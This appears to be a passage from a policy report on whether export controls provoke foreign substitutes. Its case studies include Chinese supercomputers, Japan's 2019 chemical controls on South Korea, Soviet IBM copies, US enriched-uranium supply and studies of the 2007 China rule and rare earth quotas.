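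In 1999, committees in both houses of Congress approved bills to loosen controls on encryption exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In January 2000, the Commerce Department began to allow exports of most commercial encryption, whatever the key length, after a one-time review. In 2001, the department still maintained that controls could be very effective, because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography and the new foreign producers were mostly in friendly countries.

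### The Chinese supercomputer of 2016

In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to sell its Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel confirmed to The Register (2015) that it had applied and been refused. In February 2015 the department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on a list of restricted buyers. It alleged that two of their machines had a role in "nuclear explosive activities", according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*.

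One of the two was Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. All its processors came from Intel, and its owners planned to double its speed to 110 petaflops (110 million billion calculations a second) in 2015 with more of the same chips, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel with a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. The article reports that Intel had sold the original chips at a discount of nearly 70 percent. The refusal freed Chinese chipmakers from competing with that price, which they would have struggled to match.

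In June 2016 the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer took first place with 93 petaflops, almost three times Tianhe-2's score. Chinese engineers had designed and built all 40,960 of its processors, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2016). insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) described this as a sign that China was well on its way to doing without American processor companies.

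The timing suggests that TaihuLight was not a response to the Intel refusal. Only 22 months passed between the Commerce Department's notice to Intel and TaihuLight's first ranking, which is very little time to design a processor, manufacture tens of thousands of them and build a supercomputer. The research centre responsible had already finished another supercomputer, the Sunway BlueLight, in 2011 using an older chip from the same ShenWei family, according to TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93 Petaflop Machine*. That older chip, the family's third generation, managed about 140 billion calculations a second. TaihuLight's chip managed about 3,060 billion, a 22-fold improvement in five years.

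TaihuLight's chip had a serious weakness in its memory. According to an analysis by Karl Rupp, each quarter of the processor could do 765 billion calculations a second but fetch only 34 billion bytes in that time. Numbers in scientific work usually take eight bytes each, so the chip had to use every number about 180 times before fetching another, or else sit idle. The test used for the rankings solves an enormous set of equations and allows that much reuse, but many scientific programs don't. The designers had aimed for very efficient arithmetic, as The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer* notes, and they achieved it. But despite TaihuLight's first place in the rankings, a laboratory free to choose might not have preferred its chip to Intel's.

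The refusal had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2 itself. Its engineers replaced the Xeon Phi chips with a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and had the upgraded machine running by 2018, about three years later than planned. They kept the ordinary Xeon processors they already owned. So the restriction probably did lead to one Chinese substitute, though it was less famous than TaihuLight and replaced only part of the machine.

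### One Japanese order and three chemicals

On 1 July 2019 Japan's trade ministry, METI, announced that exporters would need a separate licence for every sale of three chemicals to South Korea. Until then a single licence could cover many shipments over several years. The chemicals were hydrogen fluoride, which chip factories use to etch and clean wafers; photoresist, a light-sensitive coating for printing circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, a material for flexible screens. METI's *Partial Revision of the Notice on the Export Trade Control Order* (2019) cited a collapse of trust between the two countries and "inappropriate" cases in the handling of exports. Many people in both countries saw the change as retaliation for a 2018 ruling by South Korea's Supreme Court that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

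Japan never banned the exports, and it restored its earlier licensing rules in March 2023. Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, treats the episode as a threat that Japan did not carry out. Even so, trade in the three chemicals moved in different directions.

| Chemical | Korean imports from Japan, July 2019 to December 2020 (previous 18 months = 100) | Japan's share of imports, January 2018 to June 2019 | Japan's share, July 2019 to December 2020 |
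|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 12 | 43% | 11% |
| Photoresist | 110 | 94% | 94% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 83 | 45% | 40% |

All of these figures come from Kim, who leaves Belgium out of the photoresist shares. Other sources give very different numbers for polyimide. CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019) puts Japan's share at 94 percent, while Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2024) puts it at 21 percent for 2018. The sources use different customs categories, and the material Japan restricted is only a small part of Makioka and Zhang's category.

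Hydrogen fluoride is the successful case. Makioka and Zhang estimated that the new rules cut Japan's sales of it to South Korea by 96.8 percent in the first three months, based on a comparison with Japan's sales of similar chemicals and its sales to other countries. Japan's regulators examined export applications for hydrogen fluoride more strictly because they class it as a chemical-weapons material.

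Delays in getting licences probably explain much of the initial fall, because imports had already dropped by 82 percent in July 2019. Kim attributes the fall to Korean buyers choosing other suppliers once Japanese supplies became harder to import, but that can't explain all of it, since Korean chipmakers could hardly have tested and approved a new supplier within the month. Trying out a substitute means stopping a production line, according to Mizuho Bank's *Effects of Tighter Export Controls towards South Korea on the Semiconductor Materials Industry* (2023).

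Korean companies soon produced substitutes for Japanese hydrogen fluoride. In January 2020 Soulbrain could mass-produce the liquid at 99.9999999999 percent (twelve nines) purity, roughly what the leading Japanese producer advertised. SK Materials began mass-producing hydrogen fluoride gas in June. Soulbrain's sales rose from 470 billion won in 2020 to about a trillion won in 2022, according to Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. By 2022 South Korea was buying 88 percent less chip-grade hydrogen fluoride from Japan, by value, than in 2018.

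Korean firms might have replaced the Japanese material anyway, but probably much more slowly. Japan's share of their imports had already fallen from 72 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in early 2019, or about three percentage points a year, according to Wccftech's *Semiconductor Raw Material Import Critical For South Korean Industry*. After July 2019 it fell another 32 points in 18 months, which would have taken about ten years at the earlier pace. Mizuho Bank gives good reasons to think the last part of the decline would have been slow. Samsung and SK Hynix had known about the risk at least since the 2011 earthquake in Japan interrupted supplies, but importing was efficient and nobody wanted to stop a working line to test an alternative. The bank thinks Japanese producers might have kept their sales if the government had not changed the rules.

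South Korea became less dependent on Japan, but it didn't become self-sufficient. In 2022 it imported $215 million of hydrogen fluoride of all grades, about the same as in 2018, according to OEC, a trade database. China supplied $176 million of that, or about 82 percent, up from 63 percent in 2018. For at least some of their supply, Korean factories were now exposed to decisions by the Chinese government instead of the Japanese government.

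Overall trade figures for photoresist are a poor guide to the effect of Japan's controls, because Japan restricted only the type used in EUV lithography, which made up less than 1 percent of its customs category by weight. Korean firms responded by stockpiling. Imports from Japan nearly doubled in July 2019, fell sharply two months later, and returned to normal within about a year. Japan eased the photoresist rules in December 2019.

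Imports from Belgium also jumped, mostly because the price per kilogram rose, which suggests that Korean buyers were now buying the expensive EUV type there. Makioka and Zhang count this as a successful substitution, but Kim's view that it was not is more convincing. The Belgian supplier was a joint venture of JSR, a Japanese chemical company, and Japan's exports of photoresist to Belgium rose at the same time. Samsung had avoided the licence requirement but still depended on a Japanese firm's knowledge.

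Japanese companies still held the entire world market for EUV photoresist in 2021, according to Mizuho Bank. One of them, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, started making it in South Korea that year. Samsung and SK Hynix had invested in Inpria, an American alternative, but the Japanese company JSR bought it, according to Jang's *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'*. The Korean firm Dongjin Semichem reached mass production of photoresist only at the end of 2022. Japan's share of South Korea's imports of all photoresists fell from 93 percent in 2018 to 65 percent in 2024, partly because of imports from Belgium, according to SemiMedia (2025).

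Polyimide was an intermediate case. Asia Economy reported that Japan's share dropped from 43 percent in 2019 to 33 percent in 2022, as the Korean companies Kolon and SKC built up their own production. Imports from Japan declined by about 10 percent a year at first and then by about 5 percent. The decline could be a mild effect of the restrictions or the result of ordinary competition, and the customs data are too coarse to tell which.

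Kim explains the pattern with a model in which a chipmaker facing a possible cut-off can stockpile the Japanese input or buy more from other suppliers. Fear of a refusal makes stockpiling more attractive, while the extra paperwork encourages switching. Kim infers from the volume of news coverage that firms put the chance of refusal as high as 45 percent in August 2019. The model reproduces most of what happened from one fact about each chemical, Japan's initial market share. Firms stockpiled the chemicals that came almost entirely from Japan, because they had no real alternative, and switched when other suppliers already had more than half the market.

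Jeong In-gyo, a trade economist at Inha University, told Asia Economy that because of the switch, South Korea had been paying 110 or 120 won for materials it could have imported for 100. The government had also promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to develop materials, parts and equipment at home. This subsidy was a response to the Japanese order, so it makes sense to count it as part of the order's effect, but a poorer country could not have responded in the same way.

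### Soviet copies of IBM computers

CoCom's controls on Western sales to the Soviet bloc lasted from about 1950 until 1994 and covered advanced computers for most of that time.

The Soviet-designed BESM-6 computer came close to the Western state of the art in the 1960s, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). But Soviet planners concluded that home-grown technology would not take them past the West, and they wanted machines that factories could mass-produce. In 1967 they announced Ryad, a project with their Eastern European allies to copy IBM's System/360, a family of compatible computers released in 1964. They hoped to have 35,000 copies running by 1980. Time reported that KGB agents apparently stole a System/360 from West Germany to help with the work.

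Of the stages set out earlier, the Soviet bloc's Ryad computers reached volume production but never came near parity. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, a 1978 survey of the project, describes them as "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's machines, economically important but backward by Western and Japanese standards. According to *Time*, Western experts in the late 1970s thought Soviet computing was three to ten years behind, depending on the field, and that the gap was not closing.

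A CIA report from the early 1970s suggests that CoCom's restrictions had some effect. Its analysts expected Western help to be critical to how fast the Soviet Union could mass-produce a reliable range of Ryad computers. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that changes in Western controls during the 1960s also led to changes in Soviet technology policy.

But according to the same CIA report, companies in the United States, France, Britain and Japan had already supplied machinery for making key Ryad components, and the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of Western chipmaking technology despite CoCom. Even with IBM's design and some of the tools, it still fell behind. Time blamed a work climate that discouraged experiment, and noted that the United States had more than 100 computer makers. The Soviet Union had also started late for domestic reasons. Its leaders reassessed the value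 of computing only from the late 1950s, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979), and it had long organised and funded computing differently from the West.

Copying IBM's machines added to the delay, because engineers couldn't start on a copy until IBM had finished the original. IBM released the System/370 in 1970, while the Soviet bloc was still working on its version of the 360. The bloc later copied the 370 as well.

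The Soviet system's own failings seem to have done more than the embargo to hold back Soviet computing. The BESM-6 came close to Western machines when CoCom was already well established, and the Soviet Union stayed behind in the 1970s despite getting a lot of Western technology. The embargo probably hurt most in volume production, because factories needed many good machines and steady help running them, which a few smuggled examples couldn't provide. The embargo's effect is hard to separate more precisely because no similar country had a Soviet-style economy without the embargo.

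With free access to IBM's products, the Soviet Union might have bought them and built fewer computers of its own, so CoCom may have encouraged a substitute that turned out to be mediocre. But the BESM-6 is evidence that the Soviet Union would have had some computer industry whatever CoCom did, and its armed forces would hardly have wanted to rely on American machines.

### Why lists of successful substitutes mislead

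Examples chosen because a substitute appeared can't show how often export controls lead to one. A critic of controls could cite foreign encryption, TaihuLight, Korean hydrogen fluoride, the ITAR-free satellite and perhaps enriched uranium or rare earths as evidence that restricting a technology always produces a rival supplier, but the list would be the same whether substitutes follow nine controls in ten or one in ten.

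The Japanese order shows how misleading a list of successes can be. It put hydrogen fluoride and EUV photoresist under the same rules on the same day, and the same Korean companies, backed by the same government, bought both. Such a list would include hydrogen fluoride but omit photoresist, which is arguably the closer parallel to an advanced AI chip because so few firms can make it.

Failures are also harder to find. A new encryption product is advertised, but nobody announces that a customer stockpiled for six months and then went back to the old supplier. Governments also like to announce successes. In July 2021 President Moon Jae-in declared that South Korea had achieved self-reliance in materials, parts and equipment. *Only Brief Success in Self-Reliance of Materials, Parts, and Equipment*, by Park, Jung and Moon, reports that the country's photoresist imports from Japan rose by 12 percent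 that year to $367 million, more than before the dispute. Supporters of export controls can make the opposite mistake, overlooking successes, by citing only the Soviet Union.

A fairer method is to choose the products first and then look for substitutes. Kim did this on a small scale for a related question, whether Korean firms also moved away from Japanese chemicals that Japan had not restricted but might restrict next. Kim started with 29 chemicals that customs guides link to chipmaking and kept the 12 for which Japan was an important supplier. Kim sees signs in some of them that firms were preparing for wider controls. But over the next 18 months, Japan's share of Korean imports fell for seven of the 12 and rose for five, and the average change was a drop of only about one percentage point.

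## Did oversight survive when the United States lost its monopoly on enriched uranium?

The United States sold reactor fuel to most countries that wanted it if they accepted inspection and promised not to make weapons, whereas in the earlier cases a government tried to keep a product from certain buyers. It could insist on these conditions because, until the 1970s, no other country outside the communist bloc sold enriched uranium on a large scale.

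By 1983 European and Soviet plants could have supplied every reactor in the non-communist world outside the United States. Inspections continued. An international agency had already taken over most of them, and the new suppliers also agreed to require them. But the United States could no longer tighten the terms by itself and expect its customers to accept them.

### Reactor fuel with conditions attached

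Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most reactors need. Enrichment raises that share to about 3 percent for an ordinary power reactor and to more than 90 percent for a bomb. The original American method, gaseous diffusion, pumps a uranium gas through as many as 1,500 porous barriers, which the lighter uranium-235 molecules cross slightly faster. A centrifuge separates the same gas by spinning it and uses about 5 percent as much electricity, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a Congressional Budget Office paper (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983). Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWUs), and a large reactor needs 80,000 to 120,000 of them a year.

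The United States built three diffusion plants for its weapons programme and later used them mostly for power companies. A company sent in natural uranium, paid a fee and got back reactor fuel. Before a foreign company could do this, its government had to sign an "agreement for cooperation" with Washington. *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, sets out the usual terms. The buyer could not use the material for any nuclear explosive or pass it on without permission. The United States could inspect the buyer's sites, and could suspend the agreement and demand the material back if the buyer broke the terms. The United States once had such agreements with more than 40 countries.

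Fuel contracts depended on these agreements. In June 1974 President Nixon promised reactor fuel to Egypt and Israel, and officials signed contracts within days. GAO reported the following year that both contracts would end automatically unless each country concluded a new agreement for cooperation by September 1975 or a mutually agreed later date.

Cheap, dependable American fuel also gave other countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which can make bomb material as well as fuel. Refusing to sell would have undermined this second purpose of the sales by giving the buyer a reason to build its own plant.

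### How the monopoly ended

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty in March 1970 to develop centrifuges together. They founded a joint company, Urenco, in 1971, and it began operating in 1977. France chose the older diffusion method for a much larger plant and in 1973 set up Eurodif, whose other members came to include Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union signed contracts with France, West Germany, Sweden and Britain. By the mid-1970s it had customers in almost every western European country, according to GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1992).

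The United States then made its fuel harder to buy. Under its earlier contracts, customers could get fuel for a reactor for up to 30 years and order extra at 180 days' notice. From 1973, they had to sign eight years before the first delivery, pay part of the price in advance, and commit to buying fixed quantities for ten years, whether or not they needed the fuel. Officials wanted firmer forecasts and hoped these contracts would persuade private companies to build the next plant.

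The Arab oil embargo began a few weeks after the new contracts came out, and orders for nuclear power stations soared. By the end of June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the enrichment plants, had signed contracts or pending requests for reactors totalling 364,000 megawatts, but it could fuel only about 320,000. In August it shared out the remaining capacity and stopped taking orders for almost four years. Forty-five foreign requests received only contracts that depended on American regulators approving the use of recycled plutonium as fuel. Nixon promised to honour those contracts whether or not the regulators approved.

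Much of the shortage existed only in contracts, and the orders that had led the United States to turn customers away largely disappeared. Bill Voigt, who was in charge of uranium at the Energy Department, agreed at a 1979 hearing that utilities could never have used the fuel as fast as they had contracted for it. The exchange is in *Proposed Briefing By DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), a transcript from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed nuclear exports. For 1981, the department planned to run its plants at 36 percent of capacity.

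In March 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. It made nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons conditional on international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear work, including work that used nothing American. It also told the president to renegotiate existing agreements and extend American rights over reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. About ten kilograms of that plutonium is enough for a bomb. Japan and several European countries planned to run reactors on it and had already signed reprocessing contracts with Britain or France, so they saw the new rules as a threat to their energy supply.

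By 1983 Eurodif could produce 10.8 million separative work units (SWUs) a year, Urenco 1 million, and the Soviet Union about 3 million for export. Demand outside the United States was about 11 million. The American plants could produce 27.3 million, more than the others combined, but customers no longer had to buy from them.

Published figures for the American share can mislead, because some cover only foreign customers and others the whole non-communist market.

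| Date | US share of foreign demand | US share of the whole non-communist market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | About 100% | About 100% | GAO, 1992 |
| 1979 | 71%, by contracts | About 84% (estimate) | GAO, 1980 |
| End of 1982 | Under 60% | Under 77% (estimate) | Mahrenholz and Quasebarth |
| 1991 | No figure | Under 60% | GAO, 1992 |

The two estimates assume that the United States supplied all of its own reactors, which was nearly true, and that those reactors accounted for 43 percent of demand, as they did in 1983. On that basis, the United States still had more than three-quarters of the market in 1980, when GAO concluded that relying on enrichment for influence had become an "outdated and unrealistic idea". GAO took into account the plants that U.S. competitors were about to finish.

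### Did American restrictions create the new suppliers?

The European projects began before the American decisions usually blamed for them. The Urenco treaty came four years before the United States closed its order books and eight years before the 1978 act, and Eurodif existed as a company by 1973. GAO traces the first moves to worry about depending on a single supplier and to a wish for national independence. A monopoly causes that worry even when the seller behaves well. Britain and France also had small enrichment plants of their own by then.

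The best evidence comes from the months before the order books closed. In March 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's Brussels office reported that European utilities had little interest in long American contracts. Plans for Eurodif and Urenco were becoming more definite, and the utilities wanted to be free to buy from them. At the end of May the office expected requests for seven reactors. A month later it had received requests for 33. GAO could not fully explain the rush, but it pointed to news that Urenco would be late, doubts about Eurodif's timetable, and France's expansion of its nuclear programme in response to the oil crisis. Utilities seem to have wanted American fuel as insurance in case the European plants fell short.

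When the United States closed its order books, customers that had not yet signed lost that insurance, and the closure probably sped up the European projects. For four years a utility with a new reactor could not get a long-term American contract, just as Eurodif and Urenco were looking for customers. Brazil, which had requests pending in 1974, signed a deal with West Germany in 1975 for six to eight reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. But the oil embargo gave the same governments another reason to hurry, and Mahrenholz and Quasebarth list it beside the closure without trying to separate their effects. The closure was also not an export control, since it stopped new orders from American utilities too.

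The 1978 act came too late to explain the plants that were already starting up, but it may have driven some customers away from the United States. Between June 1978 and the hearing in July 1979, utilities cancelled American contracts for six German reactors and one Spanish one, worth about $1 billion. The German business went to Urenco and the Spanish to Eurodif. Voigt told the NRC that his price was $20 to $30 per SWU lower than theirs, against a contract price of $88.65, so price can't have been the reason. Utilities had told him they were afraid they wouldn't get their fuel out of the United States. The act had recently delayed some shipments to Europe by three or four months because the European Community had not yet agreed to renegotiate.

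Their fear made commercial sense. Enrichment accounted for less than 5 percent of what American households paid for electricity. Like the $500 part in the scanner example, it was cheap compared with what losing it could disrupt.

However, those seven contracts might well have gone to Europe even without the act. The German government was pressing its utilities to use Urenco, as Voigt admitted, and Spain part-owned Eurodif and had promised to buy a share of its output. This loyalty to European suppliers lasted despite higher prices. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1989) found that Urenco and Eurodif charged their own partners $178 and $193 per SWU when the American price was $117, but offered outsiders prices below the American one. GAO also tried to measure what the policy had cost American nuclear exporters, but its *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) concluded that nobody could determine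 it.

American decisions therefore seem to have had much more effect on how quickly the new suppliers grew, and perhaps on how large they became, than on whether they existed. The oil crisis and the closure happened too close together for anyone to estimate convincingly how many years' difference those decisions made.

### Who inspected once buyers had a choice?

In 1963, while it still had its monopoly, the United States began transferring the inspections required by its agreements to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was set up in 1957 and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, went much further by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. Members that export nuclear material must also require inspection of what they sell.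 By 1980 the treaty had 114 members.

American supply agreements applied mainly to material the United States had supplied. If a utility had switched to Soviet fuel, their inspection terms would not have covered the new fuel. But members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were subject to inspection whoever supplied their fuel.

France, which led the largest of the new suppliers, was the exception because it did not join the treaty until 1992. But it took part in the talks among the main exporters that the United States began in 1974, after India's nuclear test. The participants, who also included Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and the Soviet Union, published common guidelines in 1978, so all the main new sellers of enrichment had agreed to ask for inspection. A buyer could compare prices and delivery terms but was much less likely to find a supplier that required no inspection at all.

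These guidelines were weaker than American law, and the United States had lost the leverage to impose its stricter terms on some customers. India had two American-built power reactors at Tarapur that ran on American fuel under international inspection. After 1978, American law also required inspection of India's other nuclear sites, and India refused. Under an arrangement reached in 1982, France supplied the fuel instead. Inspectors kept their access to Tarapur, but the United States had failed to use its fuel supply to open the rest of India's programme to inspection. The European Community also resisted the new American consent rules, and presidents kept renewing an exemption for it until the two sides finished a new agreement in the mid-1990s. The supplier group adopted inspection of all peaceful nuclear activities as a shared condition in 1992, 14 years after Congress had, but made an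 exception for India in 2008.

GAO also saw advantages in having several suppliers. A country that can buy fuel from three or four of them has a harder time justifying an enrichment plant of its own. And a plant that several governments own jointly is harder for any one of them to misuse.

The IAEA's inspections continued even as most of the American supply of enriched uranium disappeared. The company that took over the US government's enrichment plants had about 40 percent of the world market in the mid-1990s, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *USEC Privatization Moves Forward*. It closed its last large-scale operations in 2013, according to E&E News' *Nuclear fuel crisis could foil industry's US revival*. Russia's state nuclear company now controls about 40 percent of the market, according to an estimate in Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private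 Sector (and Russia)*.

### Where inspection failed

No country is publicly known to have made a bomb from reactor fuel that Urenco or Eurodif sold it. This is only weak evidence that inspections worked, because ordinary reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. The countries that built weapons used plants that inspectors could not enter.

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor and a reprocessing plant, neither under IAEA inspection. The United States still had its near-monopoly on enriched uranium, but this made no difference because the reactor ran on natural uranium. South Africa, which was also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, began building an enrichment plant with its own technology in the early 1970s. It later made six bombs, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

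Pakistan's programme did owe something to the spread of enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs home in the mid-1970s. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not have to let inspectors into the plant it built. In April 1979 the United States announced that it would phase out military and economic aid because of the plant, but Pakistan carried on and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If the only enrichment plants had been American diffusion plants, there would have been no Dutch centrifuge designs to steal, though Pakistan might have found another route.

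Iraq exposed a different weakness. It was a treaty member, and inspectors regularly checked the sites and material it declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that it had also been running a large secret enrichment programme. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger form of agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, though each country decides whether to sign it.

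## Do controls cause new supply, or only come before it?

In the cases so far, other things changed at about the same time as the restriction. A telecoms crash followed the 1999 satellite rules, and an oil embargo began within weeks of the new American uranium contracts. Economists try to separate a restriction's effect from such changes by comparing the firms or products it covered with those it nearly covered.

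These studies provide fairly good evidence that some firms patent more after losing access to a foreign product. None of the modern studies measures whether those firms went on to make something customers would have chosen over the original.

### A rule that spared 18 products

In July 2006 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule on exports to China. Exporters would need a licence for certain civilian goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were intended for military use. The draft covered 77 customs product groups, including jet engines, lathes, lasers and optical fibre. After companies commented, officials dropped 18 groups. The final "China rule" of June 2007 controlled the other 59.

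The rule did not formally restrict ordinary civilian sales. But many American exporters could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties, so they avoided any sale that might expose them to penalties.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the 18 dropped groups as a comparison. It follows about 10,400 Chinese manufacturers from 2000 to 2013. The affected firms had imported at least one of the 59 controlled goods before 2007. The comparison firms had imported at least one of the dropped goods but none of the controlled ones.

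The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose 100 affected firms filed 20 patent applications in 2006 and 50 in 2010, while 100 comparison firms went from 18 to 36. We can't attribute all 30 of the affected firms' extra applications to the rule, because Chinese firms in general were patenting more. If the affected firms would also have filed 18 more without the rule, then the rule caused the other 12.

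The answer depends heavily on that assumption. If the affected firms would have filed 25 more patents anyway, the rule would have caused only 5. Nobody can observe what those firms would have done without the rule, so researchers check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before it. In this study they did, for both patents and research spending. Liu and colleagues also compared firms within the same county and year, which removes the effect of any local subsidy that went equally to all firms.

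### Imports fell and patents rose

After 2007, the value of controlled goods that affected firms bought from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison firms, and the value they bought from all countries fell by 55.4 percent. Other foreign sellers did not make up the loss. Affected firms became slightly less likely to buy controlled goods from these sellers, and the amount they spent with them did not change measurably.

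These import figures probably exaggerate the rule's effect. Every affected firm had, by definition, imported a controlled product before 2007, and no comparison firm had. A factory that bought a lathe in 2004 may not have needed another in 2008 even without the rule, so affected firms' purchases were likely to fall anyway, while comparison firms' purchases started from zero and could only rise. Liu and colleagues also ran an analysis that compares controlled products with dropped ones, rather than affected firms with comparison firms. It shows a decline too, but only three of its six estimates are statistically significant even at the loose 10 percent level.

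The results for research and patents do not have this problem, because the researchers did not choose the firms by their patents.

| Outcome for affected firms | Share of firms with any, in an average year before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in amount | Still statistically significant among closely matched firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% | No |
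| All patent applications | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% | Yes |
| Patents related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% | Yes |
| Other patents | 12% | +2.9 points | +41.6% | Yes |
| Inventors filing patents | 14% | +2.3 points | +30.4% | Yes |

The figure for research spending is the least reliable. About two-thirds of the firms spent nothing on research in an average year before the rule, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Liu and colleagues used a formula that works like a logarithm but accepts zeros, and its result depends partly on whether spending is in yuan or thousands of yuan. When they paired each affected firm with a very similar comparison firm, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. However, most of the paired firms already did research, so few of them could have started because of the rule.

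The patent results held up better. The Chinese authorities also later granted these firms more patents, so the firms were not just filing worthless applications. But most of the extra patents were unrelated to the goods the firms could no longer buy. Liu and colleagues think the firms were adapting more broadly, for instance by changing their products. It's also possible that firms using lasers and precision machine tools were in more active fields than firms using textile machinery.

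### The Chinese firms that might make a replacement

An importer can patent more without making the goods it used to import, so its Chinese suppliers are more direct evidence of new supply. Liu and colleagues compared 1,321 companies that sold to affected firms and worked in industries that make controlled goods with 677 suppliers in industries that make dropped goods.

Patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361 percent among suppliers of those goods, from a very low base, or by roughly seven applications a year for every hundred suppliers. Before the rule, about 2 percent of suppliers filed a related patent in a typical year, and that share rose by 4.4 percentage points. The suppliers' total patenting and research spending did not rise measurably, so they may have redirected their research towards the restricted goods without doing more of it.

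There are two reasons to be cautious about the supplier result. The tax records that show who sold to whom begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule, so the sample may include firms that won their customers later because they had learned to make the product. The way the study counts patents also favours suppliers of controlled goods. A lathe maker that grows will file more patents about lathes, which count as related to controlled goods, while a growing maker of textile machinery, a dropped product, will file more patents that do not count. Because patenting was rising across China, some gap would probably have opened even without the rule. However, the increase in related patents began in 2007, the year of the rule, which supports a real effect.

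### What the dropped products can't tell us

Officials chose which 18 groups to drop by considering how useful each product was to an army, then how much of it American firms exported, then whether other countries sold it. The 59 groups that stayed on the list were therefore likely to matter more to the Chinese armed forces and to be harder to buy elsewhere. The Chinese government had its own reasons to support work on militarily useful technology, and any new programme that began around 2007 would look like an effect of the rule. The parallel trends before 2007 can't rule out such a programme.

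The comparison could also understate the effect. Importers of the dropped goods knew from the 2006 draft that they had nearly lost their American suppliers, and they too may have done more research as a result.

The goods were also mostly behind the technological frontier. The rule applied to items that American firms could previously send to China without a licence, since more sensitive items were already controlled. Some of the customs groups are also much broader than the rule and include goods such as ball bearings and headphones. A firm that can patent an improved lathe is still far from being able to build a machine like ASML's.

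In the stages set out earlier, a patent can come before even a first working product, and many patents never lead to one. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and their profits did not change measurably. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patenting led to lasting improvements in technology or large gains in productivity.

### When China was the country restricting exports

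Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in products such as magnets, batteries and catalysts. In 2009 China mined 98 percent of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent. That September it halted shipments during a dispute with Japan, which had detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Prices rose between 10-fold and 45-fold, depending on the metal. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

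*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that relied heavily on hard-to-replace rare earths with those that relied on them less. Outside China, industries one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4 percent more patents for using rare earths efficiently or doing without them, and their exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Similar industries inside China, which still had plenty of rare earths, showed no clear change in either.

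Rare earths go into electric cars and wind turbines, so a boom in green technology could have produced the same pattern. Alfaro and colleagues controlled for each industry's overall patenting, and point out that the surge in new rare earth patents faded after China lifted the quotas, while green technology was still growing. They also found a patent application that the South Korean firm Daesung Electric filed about a year after prices peaked, for a position sensor without rare earth magnets. In it, the firm cited a cost problem caused by the recent price rise. Like the redesigned star tracker in the satellite case, this example connects a restriction to a particular engineering decision.

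The new patents mostly helped manufacturers use less of the restricted material, and new supply was slow to arrive. A processing plant in Malaysia started up in 2013, but the Malaysian government had approved it in 2007, three years before the quota cut. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, shut again when its owner went bankrupt, and resumed work in 2018. China's share of mining has since fallen to about 60 percent, but its share of processing is still about 90 percent. China still had enough of the market to restrict exports again in April 2025, this time in response to American tariffs. The restrictions covered seven rare earths and rare earth magnets.

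A buyer can respond to a restriction by becoming more efficient and still depend on the same supplier. How much of the restricted input it needs also matters. A motor maker can redesign its product around a weaker magnet if it accepts some extra weight, and rare earths are usually a small part of a product's cost. An AI developer can also write more efficient software, but computing power is one of its main inputs.

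### Newer studies of firms on the Entity List

Since 2018 the United States has relied much more on its Entity List, which names foreign firms that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. Officials refuse licences by default for most of the Chinese firms on it. Studies differ on whether being listed leads these firms to do more research.

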